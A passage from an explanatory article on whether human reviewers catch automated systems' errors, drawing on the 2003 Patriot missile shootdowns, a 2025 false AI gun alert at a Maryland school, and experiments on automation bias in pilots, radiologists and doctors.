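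These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, but the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it adds AI provisions to those rules.

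## Do human reviewers stop the error?

Many systems rely on a person to review the software's output before anything irreversible happens. The inattentive Uber operator and Waymo's overloaded remote staff had this role. A reviewer can stop an error only with evidence that the software lacked or misread, and enough time to use it. In 2003, the crew of a US Patriot missile battery had about a minute to judge a symbol on a screen. In 2025, officials in Maryland took about two minutes to dismiss a false gun alarm at a school, but armed police arrived 17 minutes later.

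### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. According to MIT Technology Review, its software classified objects by programmed rules and showed operators the results as icons on a screen.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew on the ground saw it on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no answer, fired, and killed both airmen.

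The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight profile matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered missiles worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. They also included the lack of an IFF reply, so when the crew queried the aircraft and got no reply, they gained no independent evidence. A fault in the Tornado's IFF equipment, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, misled both the software and the crew who queried it.

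The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The British board of inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

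Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have been fatal if the missile had been real. US investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

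Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied both shootdowns, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this safeguard failed in April. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

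Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 *Washington Post* article in the AI Incident Database. The same interference may have misled them all.

### Rare missiles in a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during a period with about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of its missile symbols would have been wrong, even though it had classified 99.99 per cent of flights correctly.

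The actual record was close to this. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that US Patriot units fired at 11 targets, two of which (18 per cent) were friendly aircraft.

Earlier tests had shown the Army that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training, which relied heavily on rote drills, did not include this information. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a battery during the war, said in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that operators saw missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft marked as missiles. Hawley describes the crews' response as automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automation, and traces it largely to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

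Automation also had clear benefits. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Hawley notes that such engagements are too fast and complex for people to control every step. The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic design suited heavy missile attacks, but not conditions in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

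Adding an approval step without better training would achieve little. Hawley, quoted in Breaking Defense, says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

Omnilert's software searches security camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen, who was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland while waiting for a ride home. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

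| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | The system issues an alert |
| 7.05 to 7.06 | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7.17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Omnilert's own staff check alerts above a certain threshold before passing them to a school, according to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*. Allen and three other students filed a lawsuit in November 2026 alleging that these reviewers missed the error, according to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. The school system's account mentions only its own reviewers.

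The state's inspector general for education investigated why the principal reported a cancelled alert, and The Baltimore Banner covered the findings. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The cancellation came in a separate text, which is easy to miss while enlarging a picture. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but did not notice the cancellation until after police had cleared the school grounds.

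According to the lawsuit, the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert, and the officer forwarded it to the police. The screenshot would not have updated if someone cancelled the alert.

Officers arrived with guns drawn, then handcuffed and searched Allen. Body-camera footage in WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* shows that they gathered round the image only afterwards, and several decided it looked more like a bag than a gun. Seeing the original evidence did not guarantee a good decision, however, because the principal had also studied the image and still reported it.

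The cause of the alert is not entirely clear. The inspector general attributed it to the position and movement of Allen's hand, while a company spokesperson blamed the image and the lighting on the bag. The inspector general found no racial bias in the system, but Allen's grandfather still believes bias played a part.

The correction did not spread as far as the alarm. People who received the alarm could pass it on to others, but the cancellation went only to the fifteen people who had received the original alert. Although ten of them worked in the police department and a police official had helped cancel the alert, the precinct still sent officers.

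A long list of recipients makes such a failure more likely. Suppose each person has a 95 per cent chance of reading a cancellation before acting on the alert. If they act independently, the chance that all 15 read it in time is 46 per cent (0.95^15). With five recipients, it is 77 per cent. A missed cancellation matters only if the person who missed it can set off a response, but one such person was enough at Kenwood.

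Omnilert apologised to the students and said that the quick cancellation of the alert showed why human review matters, according to WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026). The company is right that the review worked. It also said that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation, but the notification could not affect anyone who had not yet read it.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app rather than text messages. Once the police are involved, the school system no longer controls the notifications, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Lawyers' Committee proposes recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send anyone. A correction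 would then reach the dispatchers, the last people who could stop the response, even if the principal never saw it.

### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Experiments can separate automation bias from the other problems in these cases, because researchers can choose when the machine is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with help from an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed the advice 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted the aid.

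Professionals make similar mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign breast X-rays to standard diagnostic categories. A supposed AI system suggested the correct category for each of the first ten images, but the wrong one for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
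|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more than half the time. All the radiologists saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done without them.

Training people to use AI does not remove the effect either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those given unaltered advice.

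Explaining an AI's advice does not necessarily help a reviewer spot errors. Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), using tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Because a plausible explanation can make an error more convincing, reviewers still need separate evidence to check the answer.

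Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not by themselves improve the final decisions (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*). One reason is that people who distrust a model's answer can improve on it only if they know a better one.

Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's answer is more promising. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, though people liked the most effective ones least. A school safety office may have time for this extra step, but a missile crew may not.

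### What a reviewer needs

Baltimore County's records suggest that reviewers can stop many false alarms. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner. If the software had called the police directly, it could have sent officers to schools unnecessarily thousands of times. The figures do not show whether reviewers ever dismissed a real gun.

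The reviewers at Kenwood had several advantages over the Patriot crew. They could look at the picture, which contained evidence against the software's classification, and they had the authority to cancel the alert. Taking an extra minute did not put them in immediate danger. The Patriot crew could hold their fire, but their screen showed a threat to their own lives and they had almost no independent evidence to contradict it.

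Human reviewers who see only alerts cannot correct errors that produce no alert. Parker and Pryce report in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained* that Omnilert's system missed the gun in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Tennessee. To find a missed object, a person or another system must check the original images.

When nearly every alert is false, a reviewer may also learn to expect false alarms and dismiss a real gun. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner studied a related effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). People searching cluttered images for target objects missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did.

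Reviewers of a very reliable system have the opposite problem. They may approve its rare mistakes out of habit. Airport security software occasionally inserts fake weapons into X-ray images, which helps keep staff alert and lets managers measure how many of the fakes they miss. A school system could do the same with test alerts, provided they could never reach the police.

Authority to stop an action helps little if the reviewer has only seconds to use it. Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F/A-18 case for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair because the board judged the evidence with hindsight and the crews had acted as trained.

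ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. The Tornado case supports this, because the crew could not narrow the software's criteria or install a missing data link in the minute they had.
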